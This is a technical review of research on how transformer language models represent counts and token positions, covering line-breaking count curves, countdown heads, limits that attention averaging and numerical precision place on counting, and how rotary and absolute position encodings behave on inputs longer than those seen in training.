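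The 12-count example shows that a rippled curve, like a circle, can be rotated so that every count moves to the next one. The matrix that does this turns the slower waves by 30° and the faster ones by 60°. Most rippled curves do not allow such a rotation. The curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku is rippled rather than circular, and it is close to the wave construction. Waves explain at most 10 percent less of its variance than the same number of principal components.

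A single boundary head cannot clearly distinguish some distances. For example, one head gives similar outputs when 5 characters remain and when 17 remain. Two other heads in the same layer have different offsets. The output of one varies most when 5 to 15 characters remain, and the output of the other varies most when 10 to 20 remain. The sum of the three outputs traces an evenly spaced curve, and two principal components capture 92 percent of the variance in the representation of characters remaining. Ringing creates some false matches between distant counts and widths, but softmax gives them little weight.

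Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines. The model might use the longest one, or an average that favors recent lines. The method matters because even a perfect count would lead to a bad line break if the model had the wrong line width.

### Deciding whether the next word fits

About 90 percent of the way through its layers, the network represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next token in nearly perpendicular directions, which we can picture as the two axes of a graph. In the earlier example, eight characters remain. With its leading space, "tin" takes up four and "aluminum" takes up nine. The points (8, 4) and (8, 9) lie on opposite sides of the diagonal, so a straight line separates words that fit from words that do not.

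If the word's length and the number of characters remaining added up along one direction, their total would not determine whether the word fits. A four-character word with eight characters remaining would give the same total as a nine-character word with three remaining, but only the first would fit.

Gurnee and colleagues derived a boundary of this kind from average activations in three dimensions and applied it to real text. Its AUC was 0.91, meaning that a random place where a newline belongs would score higher than a random place where it doesn't 91 percent of the time. Some of the mistakes come from the model's guess about the next word rather than from counting. The researchers expect the full mechanism to be more complex because many words consist of several tokens.

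### Removing and replacing the count

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the count curve affects the model's output by removing the curve's leading principal components from the activations in one early layer. This greatly worsened the model's predictions where the next token was a newline and had little effect elsewhere. Removing the same number of random dimensions did much less harm. Removing the two dimensions for characters remaining also had a large effect only before newlines.

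A more precise test changed the count without removing it. At the end of the aluminum prompt, where the true count was 42, the researchers subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count c:

new activation = old activation − average for the true count + average for c

The researchers intervened in three adjacent early layers at the last two tokens, adjusting the earlier token to match. Changing only the six dimensions of the count curve was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Replacing the representation of characters remaining also changed the probability of a newline.

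The replacement test is much stronger evidence than a probe's R² because it shows that the model's output depends on position along the curve. But it used a single prompt. Every substituted average also came from counts the researchers had measured, so the test does not show what would happen if the activity moved past the measured end of the curve.

### The same curve in open models

In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), the company T-Tech looked for the same representation in models with public weights. It used 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters and measured how often each model's top prediction was a newline where a line should end. It then used linear probes to estimate the character count at every layer of seven models.

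| Model | Best probe R² | Best layer | Variance in three components | Newline accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.363 | 6 | 78.8% | 12–20% (GPT-2 family) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.491 | 18 | 98.2% | 64–75% (Gemma-3 family) |
| Pythia-410m | 0.724 | 6 | 97.4% | 63.8% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.744 | 3 | 95.4% | 36.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.791 | 5 | 97.1% | Not given |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.852 | 5 | 95.3% | 62.5% |
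| Gemma-2-9B | 0.868 | 11 | 93.9% | 77.9% |

Most of the models have a smooth curve, which supports the idea that the curve is not peculiar to Claude. Three components, rather than six, are usually enough to describe it, and the best layer is never one of the first two. GPT-2 is the clear exception, with a less orderly curve and poor line breaking. Size does not explain this, because the largest GPT-2 model predicted only 19.7 percent of newlines, far fewer than the smaller Pythia-410m. T-Tech suggests that the difference has more to do with how much formatted text the models' training data contained.

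The probe scores are a poor guide to how accurately a model predicts newlines. The two Pythia models have nearly the same R², but one predicts 64 percent of newlines and the other 36 percent. Gemma-3-4B has the second-lowest R², yet it predicts more than 60 percent of newlines, as does every other Gemma-3 model.

It is also uncertain what these probes measure. When all lines are 150 characters wide, the number of characters remaining is always about 150 minus the count, so a linear probe for one quantity works equally well for the other. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this problem by using many line widths. The single width may also have shaped the curves, since the helix fitted to the stronger models completes one turn in about 155 characters.

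*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) added a causal test in Llama-3.1-8B to prepare for training the model toward an ideal helix. At layer 5, the best linear probe had an R² of 0.86, and three principal components captured 96.8 percent of the variance among the average activations. Two components rotate as the count grows, and the third rises almost steadily. Removing these three dimensions sharply increased line-breaking errors at every width tested, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect. The probes were again fitted to text wrapped at 150 characters, so the test shows that the dimensions matter for line breaking but does not show whether they hold the count or the space remaining.

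The curve also seems to form as the model learns to predict line breaks. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small transformer to break synthetic text at a fixed width. The count curve emerged abruptly, as the model began to predict breaks accurately. Removing the count dimensions had no effect early in training but did increasing damage as the curve took shape.

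### Which quantities form a clean curve?

Models may need to count many things besides characters on a line. Gurnee and colleagues found rippled curves for the row and column numbers of large tables. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) tested table positions and three other quantities in two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B. They averaged the activations for each value, as in the line-breaking work, and measured how many principal components were needed to capture 90 percent of the variance.

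| Quantity | Values | Components needed | Linear probe on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table column | 0–8 | 1 | 98–100% correct |
| Bracket depth | 0–10 | 1 | 53–57% correct |
| Table row | 0–14 | 1–4 | 75–82% correct |
| Indentation level in Python code | 0–5 | 2–3 | 94–95% correct |
| Order of magnitude of a number | 0–8 | 4–5 | R² of 0.54–0.69 |

Bassi and Tomar conclude that a quantity forms a clean one-dimensional curve when a model can compute it locally, from the current token. A quantity that requires information from several positions, such as a table row, takes more dimensions. A number's magnitude, which depends on its meaning, forms no orderly curve.

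This explanation fits the table, but it doesn't fully account for bracket depth, because a closing bracket is the same token at depth 1 as at depth 5. The bracket result is also weaker than it looks, because one component can capture most of the variance without separating the deeper levels. In at least one layer of the smaller Gemma model, the average activations for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical, and only depth 0 stands apart. The bracket probe was at least 99 percent accurate on its training data but no more than 57 percent accurate on new data. The researchers attribute this gap to shortcuts based on particular tokens.

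The models also differed in how much their attention heads rearranged the averages. Bassi and Tomar scored each head by comparing the distances between averages before and after applying the query matrix, with 0 meaning no rearrangement. For indentation, the highest score was 0.80 in Qwen3-4B and 0.21 to 0.33 in the Gemma models, although probes worked about equally well in all three. Qwen's most active heads kept the indentation levels in order. Its heads for numerical magnitude scored almost as high but scrambled the order, so a high score alone does not show that a model has a counting mechanism like Claude's.

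To test where the information lies, Bassi and Tomar replaced a token's activity in three leading dimensions with activity from a token that had a different value. For the first four quantities in the table, probe accuracy fell by 26 to 83 percentage points, compared with at most 1 point when they replaced three random dimensions. This confirms that the probes depend on the leading dimensions, but they point out that it does not show whether the models' own output does.

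### Counting down to a target

Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct has a mechanism much like Claude's boundary heads. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, asked it for sentences with an exact number of words and a given last word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". To find where the model stored the target length, they copied activations from a prompt asking for a shorter sentence into one asking for a longer sentence. Copying the activations at the token "-word" made the model favor ending the sentence at the shorter length. This worked from about layer 4 to layer 18 and then largely stopped, which suggests that the model passes the target length to later tokens at layer 18.

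Three heads in that layer, which Dunefsky and colleagues call *countdown heads*, use the stored length. One is most active early in the sentence, another starts responding around the middle, and the third responds most strongly at the end. Their combined output rises smoothly and peaks just before the target length.

The model also uses the same heads when the prompt doesn't state a length. The researchers gave it two random strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters and let it continue a third. They then replaced the activations at the closing marks of the first two strings with activations from prompts whose strings had 10 to 24 characters. The model predicted that the third string would end near the shorter length, almost as accurately as if it had seen short strings. This was another causal test, covering more lengths than the substitution in the aluminum prompt.

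The geometry also matches. For strings of 5 to 49 characters, the heads' keys lie on a curve of target lengths, and their queries lie on a similar curve of current positions. In two of the three heads, queries and keys match best when the current position is about equal to the target length. In the third, earlier positions match longer targets. The key-query similarities also show ringing.

Dunefsky and colleagues then searched ordinary text and chat logs for strong countdown signals and found them near the ends of DNA sequences, cryptographic hashes, text-table cells and tweets quoted in news articles. One mechanism seems to serve many tasks, so a limit on its range could affect all of them. However, strong activity does not show that the model needed the heads in each case. Similarly, *How Much is Left?* (2026) reports that language models linearly encode how much of their answer remains,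 but its results do not show that the models use this estimate.

The 70-billion-parameter model's sentences almost always have the right length when the target is below 11 words. Above that, errors slowly increase, but the median error is still less than 4 words at a target of 24. A loss of resolution at larger counts could produce this pattern, but longer sentences with a fixed last word may also be harder to plan. Dunefsky and colleagues measured the errors in sentences and the curves in random strings, so their results cannot show whether the curve gets less precise at the lengths where errors start to increase.

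### Place cells and boundary cells

*Place cells* are neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular location. Gurnee and colleagues compare the ten character-count features to place cells because each feature is active over a particular range of counts. They also say that the features' widening ranges resemble how brains represent numbers. They compare the features for characters remaining to *boundary cells*, neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular distance from a wall.

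Gurnee and colleagues call these parallels suggestive but say "the analogies are not perfect". They note that some aspects of the model's representations are specific to the residual stream, where many kinds of information must share a limited number of dimensions. Their simulation of 100 points, which had no neurons, task or counting mechanism, also produced a rippled curve like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Two systems can therefore share this shape without computing the quantity or making errors in the same way.

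## Which attractor predictions should carry over to a transformer?

An attractor network counts by updating one stored state, so an error at the tenth item is still there at the thousandth unless something corrects it. A transformer can recount from the text at every token. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, the first-layer heads that count characters have no access to the count from the previous token, so a disturbance to that count does not affect them. Attractor theory predicts errors that arise from repeatedly updating a single state, so a similar-looking count curve is not enough reason to apply its predictions to these heads.

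Some errors add up in both systems, however. Suppose the embedding of a six-letter word encodes its length as 5. Every later count on that line includes the word, so all those counts come out too low. If many words have small, independent errors, the typical error in the count grows as the square root of the number of words, as in diffusion. Square-root growth would therefore not show that a transformer carries a state forward.

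Researchers could tell the two systems apart by changing the count in the residual stream at one token, leaving the text as it is, and looking at the counts at later tokens. Those counts would all shift by the same amount in a recurrent counter, but would not change in a transformer that recounts from the text.

### Carrying a count forward, one layer at a time

Ouellette, Pfister and Jud (2023), in *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers*, distinguish parallel counting, in which attention adds up all the items at once, from iterative counting, in which the model keeps a running total. A transformer can do some iterative counting, since a token could read the total at the previous token and add one. But the model processes all the tokens of a prompt together, layer by layer, so a token can read only what was computed at earlier tokens in lower layers. Shaffy, Dhakal and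 colleagues (2026), in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, point out that each step of the count therefore takes a layer. A 32-layer model could pass a running total along only about 32 times.

Ouellette and colleagues infer that an iterative counter of fixed depth must fail at some count. Shaffy and colleagues note that this limit applies only to a literal running counter. A model could instead count blocks of ten items in parallel and then add up the block counts.

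Some language models seem to carry a count forward rather than simply recount everything from the text. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) replaced the internal states at the end of a list with those from the last 8 to 12 items of a list of a different length, from layer 5 or 8 upward, and left the text unchanged. When the list continued, gpt-oss-20b gave the total that followed from the transplanted count in 10 of 13 cases, Gemma-4-26b in 9 of 20, and gpt-oss-120b in 7 of 18. Even so, the number of layers limits how many times an error can pass from one running total to the next, and an attractor has no such limit.

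A recurrent network can apply the same step to as many items as it receives. Ouellette and colleagues cite earlier experiments on seven formal languages that require counting. LSTMs generalized perfectly on all seven, while transformers failed on three.

Delays should also affect the two systems differently. Noise moves an attractor's stored value during a pause, even when there is nothing new to count. A transformer computes nothing between tokens, so waiting cannot harm its count, but filler text can because it competes with the items for attention. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) hid five short records in longer passages and asked models how many there were. When answering directly, Ministral-3-8B was right 73 percent of the time in passages of 1,000 tokens but only 17 percent in passages of 20,000. The count was five in both cases, so a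 forecast based on the count alone would have missed the drop.

### Loops through written text and repeated layers

A transformer has a loop when it generates text, because each token it produces becomes part of its input at every later step. The loop can run for thousands of steps.

The model now has to write its count in words, which are discrete. If its internal estimate is 7.2 and it writes "7", later steps can start from exactly 7. This removes small drifts, as re-encoding does in the navigation networks. The remaining errors are mistakes about whole items, such as skipping a record or listing it twice.

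Shan and colleagues compared direct answers with answers that followed written reasoning, in 12 groups of models. In passages of 1,000 tokens, the median accuracy of direct answers was 100 percent for 3 records, 30 percent for 10 and zero for 20. With written reasoning, accuracy stayed high over a wider range of counts. In Qwen3-8B, they also used a classifier that matched each internal state to the nearest average. It identified the running count 98 percent of the time while the model was listing records, but only 46 percent while it was reading the passage.

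If each step of the written list fails independently with probability p, the chance of counting N records correctly is about (1 − p)ᴺ. With p at 1 percent, accuracy is 80 percent for 22 records and 20 percent for 160. For any p, the list length that gives 20 percent accuracy is about 7.2 times the length that gives 80 percent. The formula assumes that p stays constant along the list and that an omission never cancels a double count.

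Written reasoning helps much less when the items are identical. A note such as "37 so far" is useful only if the model can find the 37th item again, and Dai and Fan point out that nothing in a row of identical letters shows which one the note refers to. They compared 77 models with and without reasoning, and the median change in how far the models could count was zero. In *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) saw that Gemma 2, when counting step by step, lost its place and added items that were not in the list.

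The Universal Transformer, a looped transformer, applies the same block of layers repeatedly until a separate network halts it. Because one function keeps acting on its own output, researchers could measure a flow on its manifold, as Ságodi and colleagues did for recurrent networks. But every pass processes the whole list, so errors should accumulate with the number of passes, and would grow with the count only if longer lists took more passes. A test for attractor-like drift would therefore keep the list fixed and vary the number of passes.

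### What averaging does to a count

An attention head computes an average, which preserves proportions but not counts, so the lists "a b" and "a b a b" have the same average. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer cannot count if it has no positional encoding and every token can attend to the whole input. A single distinctive token, such as a marker at the end of the list, removes this obstacle. If a head spreads its attention evenly over n items and one marker, the marker's share is 1/(n + 1), which determines n.

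Shaffy and colleagues analyze a slightly more general case, in which the marker gets γ times as much attention as one item. The items' combined share is then n/(n + γ), and adding one more item changes it by

γ / [(n + γ)(n + γ + 1)]

This gap is nearly constant while n is far below γ and shrinks in proportion to 1/n² once n is well above γ. With γ = 1, the gap is 0.0076 between 10 and 11 items and about 0.0001 between 100 and 101.

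The effect on the answer depends on how later computation uses the share. The simplest method multiplies it by γ, giving an estimate of γn/(n + γ), which is too low by n²/(n + γ). With γ = 20,000, the estimate rounds to the correct count up to 100. At 200 items it is 198, at 400 it is 392, and at 1,000 it is 952. Someone who measured γ on short lists could predict all these errors, and a count manifold would have to support the same kind of forecast. But this model has one attention layer and no MLP, and a real transformer's later layers could straighten the curve or bend it further.

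Counting correctly up to a maximum length L in this way requires γ to be of order L² and the norms of the weight vectors to grow in proportion to L. Shaffy and colleagues suggest that this may explain some failures on longer inputs, because training up to length L may produce weights just large enough for L, and no weights of that size could count much further. They call this a hypothesis for larger models because their proof covers only a single layer.

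Their results also qualify an earlier conclusion about layer normalization, the step that rescales a transformer's activations to a standard size. Ouellette and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to count colored cells in grids of up to 6 × 6. The standard version was right about 30 percent of the time or less, even on grid sizes used in training. A version without softmax and layer normalization was right every time on grids of up to 100 × 100. They concluded that both operations erase information about quantity. According to Shaffy and colleagues, the effect of normalization depends on where it occurs. Normalizing after attention turns the straight line of counts into an arc, where the angle represents the count. If the model can also learn a scale for each dimension, the weights need to grow only as L^(3/4), which is slower than without normalization.

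A model can avoid large weights by learning a separate score for each possible count and choosing the count with the highest score. Averaging moves neighboring counts closer together without changing their order, so the right count can still score highest. But in the trained models of Shaffy and colleagues, the smallest gap between the highest score and the next fell from about 0.001 when the longest list had 100 tokens to 0.000001 when it had 1,000. Language models also choose among tokens by score, so they seem more likely to confuse neighboring counts than to undercount consistently.

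### How far the proofs reach

Yehudai and colleagues find that a transformer's ability to count how often the last token occurs in a list depends on whether the vocabulary is larger than the number of dimensions in the residual stream. If the vocabulary is no larger, every token can have its own perpendicular direction, and a one-layer transformer can solve the task exactly. If it is larger, the model can instead attend only to copies of the last token. Each of c copies then gets 1/c of the attention, and an MLP has to turn 1/c back into c. They prove that doing this precisely enough for lists of n tokens requires an MLP whose width grows in proportion to n.

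They also give a general bound. For some list of N + 1 tokens, the error is at least

N/2 − (HK₁K₂)ᴸ R / (m^(1/d) − 1)

Here H is the number of heads per layer, L the number of layers, m the vocabulary size, d the number of dimensions, and R the largest size of an embedding. K₁ and K₂ limit how much the attention and MLP layers can magnify a difference between inputs. The proof takes the two tokens with the most similar embeddings and compares a run of one with a run of the other. A network that magnifies differences too little cannot distinguish the two runs, although their correct counts differ by about N.

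For fixed weights, the bound guarantees failure only on long enough inputs, probably far longer than any used in practice. With 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary and 4,096 dimensions, 1/(m^(1/d) − 1) is about 350. Even if the rest of that term were 1, the bound would not guarantee failure on lists of fewer than about 700 tokens. If each of 32 layers could double a difference, that threshold would be four billion times higher. The proof is also about confusing one token with another, not about confusing 50 copies with 51.

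Barbero and colleagues address that second mistake. They compare a sequence with a copy that repeats the last token once, and prove that the final activations for the two become arbitrarily similar as the sequence grows. They call this *representational collapse*. The proof assumes that information from the positional encoding fades to zero with distance. The remaining difference disappears completely only when numerical precision is limited.

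Rounding can make counts indistinguishable even on short lists. A common 16-bit format, bf16, stores numbers between 0.5 and 1 in steps of 1/256. With γ = 1, the items' combined share is 0.947 for 18 items and 0.950 for 19, and both round to 0.949. The marker's share is smaller, and the format stores smaller numbers in finer steps, so that share would keep all counts distinct up to about 180. The length at which counts become indistinguishable therefore depends on both the format and how the model encodes the counts.

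In Gemma 7B, the difference between the two sequences was close to the limit of numerical precision after about 50 repeated digits. It lasted longer when the digits varied. In a copying task, commas after every third digit kept the activations apart. Barbero and colleagues had to measure the lengths at which these effects occur because the theorem does not give them.

*Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the collapse proof also assumes the value vectors carry no positional information. This is true of rotary encoding, the most widely used method, but not of every alternative. The later paper proves a related limit without that assumption, but still requires the positional encodings to be bounded.

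Attention also has trouble singling out one token in a long input. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that with a finite vocabulary, continuous layers and heads that attend to the whole input, every attention weight must eventually fall in proportion to 1/n as the input length n grows. These conditions limit the spread between a head's highest and lowest attention scores, and the spread determines the length at which the weights start to fall. In Gemma 2B, the average spread on one code file was 5.7. A head with that spread can put at most half its attention on one token among 300, and at most 9 percent among 3,000. The head with the largest spread, 14.8, could still put half its attention on one token among 2.6 million.

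Falling weights are useful for a head that counts by averaging, because the size of the weight gives the count, but they are a problem for a head that first has to find something, such as the newline that starts the current line. When Veličković and colleagues trained a small attention model to find the largest of up to 16 items, its accuracy fell gradually on larger sets, from 81 percent at 256 items to 23 percent at 4,096, so loss of sharpness need not cause a sudden failure. The theorem also doesn't apply to models whose attention weights don't have to sum to one, or whose heads look only at nearby tokens.

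### Error patterns and how to test for them

Each fault known from attractor networks has a possible counterpart in a transformer. The last column of the table gives the increase in input length over which exact accuracy would fall from 80 to 20 percent.

| Fault | Possible cause in a transformer | Expected errors | Fall from 80% to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | Independent errors in the items' contributions | Too high or too low; typical size grows as √n | 26-fold |
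| Systematic drift | The same bias for every item | Always in one direction; size grows in proportion to n | Abrupt, once the bias adds up to half an item |
| Lost resolution | Averaging moves neighboring counts closer together | Near misses in both directions; typical size grows as n² | 2.3-fold |
| End of the learned range | A count, or a distance between tokens, larger than any in training | Answers stay near the largest familiar count or become erratic | Can be abrupt |
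| Wrap-around | Later layers read a periodic code beyond one period | Off by a whole period | Abrupt |

For diffusion, suppose each item adds an independent error with standard deviation s. After n items, the total error has standard deviation s√n. The rounded answer is right when the total error is smaller than 0.5. For normally distributed errors, this happens 80 percent of the time when 0.5 equals 1.28 standard deviations, and 20 percent of the time when it equals 0.253. For accuracy to fall from 80 to 20 percent, the standard deviation has to grow by a factor of 1.28/0.253, or 5.06, so n has to grow by a factor of 5.06², or about 26. A model that counts 20 items with 80 percent accuracy would therefore still be right 20 percent of the time at about 510 items.

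With lost resolution, the noise stays the same and the gaps between neighboring counts shrink. The answer is right when the noise is smaller than half the gap. For accuracy to fall from 80 to 20 percent, that half-gap has to shrink from 1.28 to 0.253 standard deviations of the noise, again a factor of 5.06. Because the gap is proportional to 1/n², n only has to grow by √5.06, or about 2.25. The model that was 80 percent accurate at 20 items would therefore be 20 percent accurate at 45.

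Neither ratio depends on the amount of noise, so researchers can test them without measuring it. But both depend on other assumptions:

- If the errors are whole items, with omissions and double counts equally likely, the 26-fold range shrinks to about 18-fold.
- If the noise comes from the items themselves, averaging reduces it as the list grows, and the 2.3-fold range becomes 2.9-fold.
- If n is not well above γ, the gaps shrink more slowly. When accuracy is 80 percent at n = γ, the fall takes a 3.5-fold increase in length, and when it is 80 percent at a tenth of γ, it takes nearly 15-fold.
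- If the typical error grows in proportion to n, as it would if the gain varied from one prompt to the next, the range is 5.1-fold.

A measured range of about 3-fold would therefore count against diffusion but would not identify a single cause.

An abrupt fall in accuracy is ambiguous as well. Suppose a model without noise counts each item as 0.99. It answers correctly up to 49 items, then its exact accuracy drops to zero, although it still counts the same way. The wrong answers would distinguish this bias from an edge in the model's range. A biased model is one short at 100 items and two short at 200, while a model whose range ends at 50 answers 50 in both cases. With a code that repeats every 100 items, the answer is 100 short. Dai and Fan found abrupt collapses in language models and report some wrong answers that are off by exactly 100, but a model could also make that error without a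 periodic code.

Nested brackets would show whether a failure at the edge of the model's range leaves a lasting error, as it does in a line attractor. Suppose a model can represent depths only up to 12, and a string opens brackets to depth 15, then closes them back to depth 5. A line attractor's count would stop at 12, then fall by 10 as the brackets close, ending at 2. A transformer that recounts the opening and closing brackets at each position could be wrong at depth 15 and right again at depth 5.

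All these predictions assume the fault is in the count itself. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) reports that linear probes recovered the count in some models with an R² above 0.99, but along directions almost perpendicular to those the output layer uses for digits. Retraining only the nine rows of the output layer that score digits raised accuracy from at most 50 percent to between 61 and 100 percent on four tasks. Such a failure need not follow any pattern in the table, because the count's resolution could be intact.

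Lists of identical items also contain no random input noise. Every copy of the letter "a" has the same embedding, and only its position differs. Any error in how the model represents the letter would repeat for every copy, producing a bias rather than diffusion. If the model also computes exactly and always chooses the highest-scoring token, it gives the same answer every time, so its accuracy at each length is either 0 or 100 percent.

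Researchers can still get intermediate percentages by pooling neighboring lengths, but the trials are not independent, since lists of 50 and 51 items share their first 50. They can also repeat the same prompt, because models served over the internet sometimes vary their answers even at the setting that should prevent it, but that variation may not come from the count. A fair test of the 26-fold prediction would use many different lists at each length, with varied items, such as words of different lengths on a line.

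## Does the geometry of position features predict length-generalization failure?

A long list can be difficult for a transformer because it contains more items than any list in training, or because its last tokens are at positions that no training input reached. Positions are easier to analyze than counts because designers choose the positional encoding before training, so we can calculate much of what it will do at length 48 in a model trained at length 16.

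### Three encodings past the training length

The simplest encoding, *learned absolute*, is a table with one vector for each position. Training adjusts a vector only when an input reaches its position. If the longest training input has 16 tokens, the vector for position 17 keeps its random starting value, or shrinks toward zero if training uses weight decay. Even if the trained vectors form a smooth curve, like GPT-2's helix, we cannot extend the curve to find the vector for position 17, because training never moved that vector onto it.

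*Rotary position embedding* (RoPE) has no table. It groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and treats each pair as a point (x, y) in a plane. At position p, it rotates the point by an angle of pω:

x′ = x cos(pω) − y sin(pω)

y′ = x sin(pω) + y cos(pω)

Each pair has its own frequency ω. With h pairs, numbered from n = 0 to h − 1, the usual choice is ωₙ = B^(−n/h) radians per token, where B is a constant called the base. For a query at position i and a key at position j, each pair adds

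|q| |k| cos(φ + (i − j)ω)

to the product qᵢ · kⱼ. Here |q| and |k| are the distances of the two points from the origin, and φ is the angle between them before rotation. The positions matter only through the distance i − j. The pairs resemble grid modules with different periods, except that a slow pair may not complete a single turn in any training input.

A transformer can also track position without a position encoding, because its *causal mask* lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If a head attends evenly to all available tokens, the share that goes to a recognizable first token gives the position, just as a marker's share gives a count. Past the training length, this share is smaller than any the later layers processed in training, and neighboring positions become harder to tell apart.

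### A fast and a slow rotation

Suppose a head has two pairs, a fast one that turns by 45° per token and a slow one that turns by 3°. Inputs of 16 tokens contain distances from 0 to 15, and inputs of 48 tokens contain distances up to 47.

| Distance | Fast pair | Slow pair | Cosine of slow angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45° | 3° | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0° | 24° | 0.91 |
| 15 | 315° | 45° | 0.71 |
| 16 | 0° | 48° | 0.67 |
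| 30 | 270° | 90° | 0 |
| 47 | 315° | 141° | −0.78 |

The fast pair repeats every 8 tokens, so the longer inputs contain no new angles for it. The slow pair's angles range from 0° to 45° in training, and the longer inputs add new ones from 48° to 141°. If the head uses the slow pair to favor a certain kind of token (with φ = 0), this preference weakens with distance, disappears at 30 tokens and then reverses. Anyone who knew φ and ω could predict the reversal without running the model on a long input.

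*LeRoPE* (2026) is a version of RoPE in which the model learns its own frequencies. The contribution of its dominant frequency band follows a wave with a period of about 2.2 times the training length. The contribution is negative for the first half of the period, so it should turn positive at about 1.1 times the training length. Beyond that length, the model does get worse more sharply than one with ordinary RoPE. The frequencies are available as soon as training ends, but the study used them to explain the decline after measuring it.

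Large models have many slow pairs. Wu, Du and Peng (2026) calculate in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* that, with typical settings, the fastest pair completes more than 5,000 turns in 32,768 tokens and the slowest completes about a hundredth of one. According to *CoPE* (2026), 29 of 64 pairs never complete a turn in pretraining. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) gives a figure equivalent to 18 of 64 pairs for LLaMA 2. Researchers often blame these pairs for failures on long inputs, which suggests that a model will fail when an input is long enough to produce angles that did not occur in training.

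### The shift task

In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) compared RoPE with learned absolute position vectors on a task that depends only on position. At every position, the model had to output the token three places earlier. The transformers had two layers with four heads each and were trained on random sequences of 8 to 16 tokens. At length 48, the RoPE model's accuracy was still 1.00, while the absolute model's had fallen to 0.37.

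Singh and colleagues then plotted how much the head responsible for the shift attended to each distance. At length 16, attention peaked three tokens back with both RoPE and absolute vectors. At length 48, the profile was unchanged with RoPE but spread over many distances with absolute vectors.

The RoPE result follows from the formula, which gives a token three places back the same score at position 40 as at position 10. The head therefore still attends most to the same distance unless one of the new, larger distances scores higher. In the absolute model, the score for a given distance can change with position. That model remained accurate at the first 16 positions but was near chance at the rest. Its overall accuracy on inputs of 24, 32 and 48 tokens was 66, 51 and 37 percent, close to the share of positions that the first 16 make up (67, 50 and 33 percent).

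A one-layer version gave one answer per sequence, about the token a fixed distance before the last one. In this version, the absolute model dropped to near chance (about 7 percent, where chance is 5) once inputs exceeded 16 tokens. Its head attended to a fixed position inside the trained range, regardless of where the target was. Weight decay moved that position but did not improve accuracy. Stretching the table of vectors, reusing the last trained vector and rescaling the position numbers did not improve accuracy either.

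Other distance-based encodings also transferred their rule to longer inputs, but it was not always the right rule. ALiBi, which lowers a token's score in proportion to its distance, always favors the nearest token. Its accuracy was 97 percent when the target was one token back and at most 13 percent when it was two back. A learned score for each range of distances, as in Google's T5 model, could select either target, but accuracy fell from 100 percent to 44 percent at length 48.

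These experiments also count against the simple prediction that a model will fail when longer inputs produce unfamiliar angles. The one-layer RoPE model had 32 pairs and a base of 10,000, so only its 4 fastest pairs complete a turn within 16 tokens. Its accuracy at length 48 was still 1.00 when the target was two tokens back. A new angle does harm only if the head relies on that pair and the cosine changes enough to alter which token gets the most attention.

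### Did the attention profile predict the failure?

At length 16, both models' profiles peaked in the right place, so the location of the peak could not have predicted which model would fail. The smeared profile at length 48 describes the failure but did not predict it. The type of encoding did predict which model would fail, and for the model with absolute encoding, the training length alone was enough to predict accuracy almost correctly at every test length.

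Geometry has a better chance of predicting failure when the encoding stays the same, as in a control experiment by Singh and colleagues, who trained one-layer RoPE models with and without softmax. They measured how closely the keys clustered around a shared direction by dividing the squared length of the mean key by the keys' average squared length. They also measured the cosine between the average query and the average key after rotating the key to the target distance. Both measurements use vectors taken before the position-dependent rotation, so neither needs long inputs.

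| Attention | Head width | Accuracy at 16 | Accuracy at 48 | Shared direction | Alignment with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 16 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Softmax | 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| No softmax | 64 | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| No softmax | 128 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.01 | −0.04 |

The models without softmax were almost as accurate as the softmax models within the training range, but their internal geometry was very different and they failed at length 48. The same geometric measurements did not predict the narrow softmax model's failure, since they were nearly identical for that model and the wider one.

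What the narrow model lacks is enough frequencies to suppress the other tokens, each of which takes a little attention away from the target. If r is the average attention on another token, relative to the attention on the target, then the target's share at length L is

a(L) = 1 / (1 + (L − 1)r)

Singh and colleagues' figures can be used to forecast the target's share at length 48 from its share at length 16. They fitted a similar formula themselves, but to measurements that included the long inputs, so their fit was not a forecast. With one head, the share at length 16 was 0.83, which gives an r of 0.014. If r stays constant, the share at length 48 should be 0.61, and the measured value was 0.69. Splitting the same width among four heads lowered the share at length 16 to 0.63, which gives a forecast of 0.35 at length 48. The measured value was 0.30.

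The forecasts are off by less than 0.1 and rank the two models correctly, but they predict attention rather than accuracy. The one-head model still answered correctly at length 48 with only 0.69 of its attention on the target, so to predict failure we would also need to know how much attention the later computation requires.

### A familiar length with unfamiliar distances

A model can also fail even when all its rotation angles occurred in training. In *Distance generalization in transformers*, Nevermann and Gros (2026) kept every input at 256 tokens and varied the delay before the model had to copy a group of 10 tokens. Models with RoPE, with ALiBi and with no positional encoding all learned to copy at the training delays of 15 to 25 tokens. At other delays, the models without an encoding usually did best and those with RoPE did worst.

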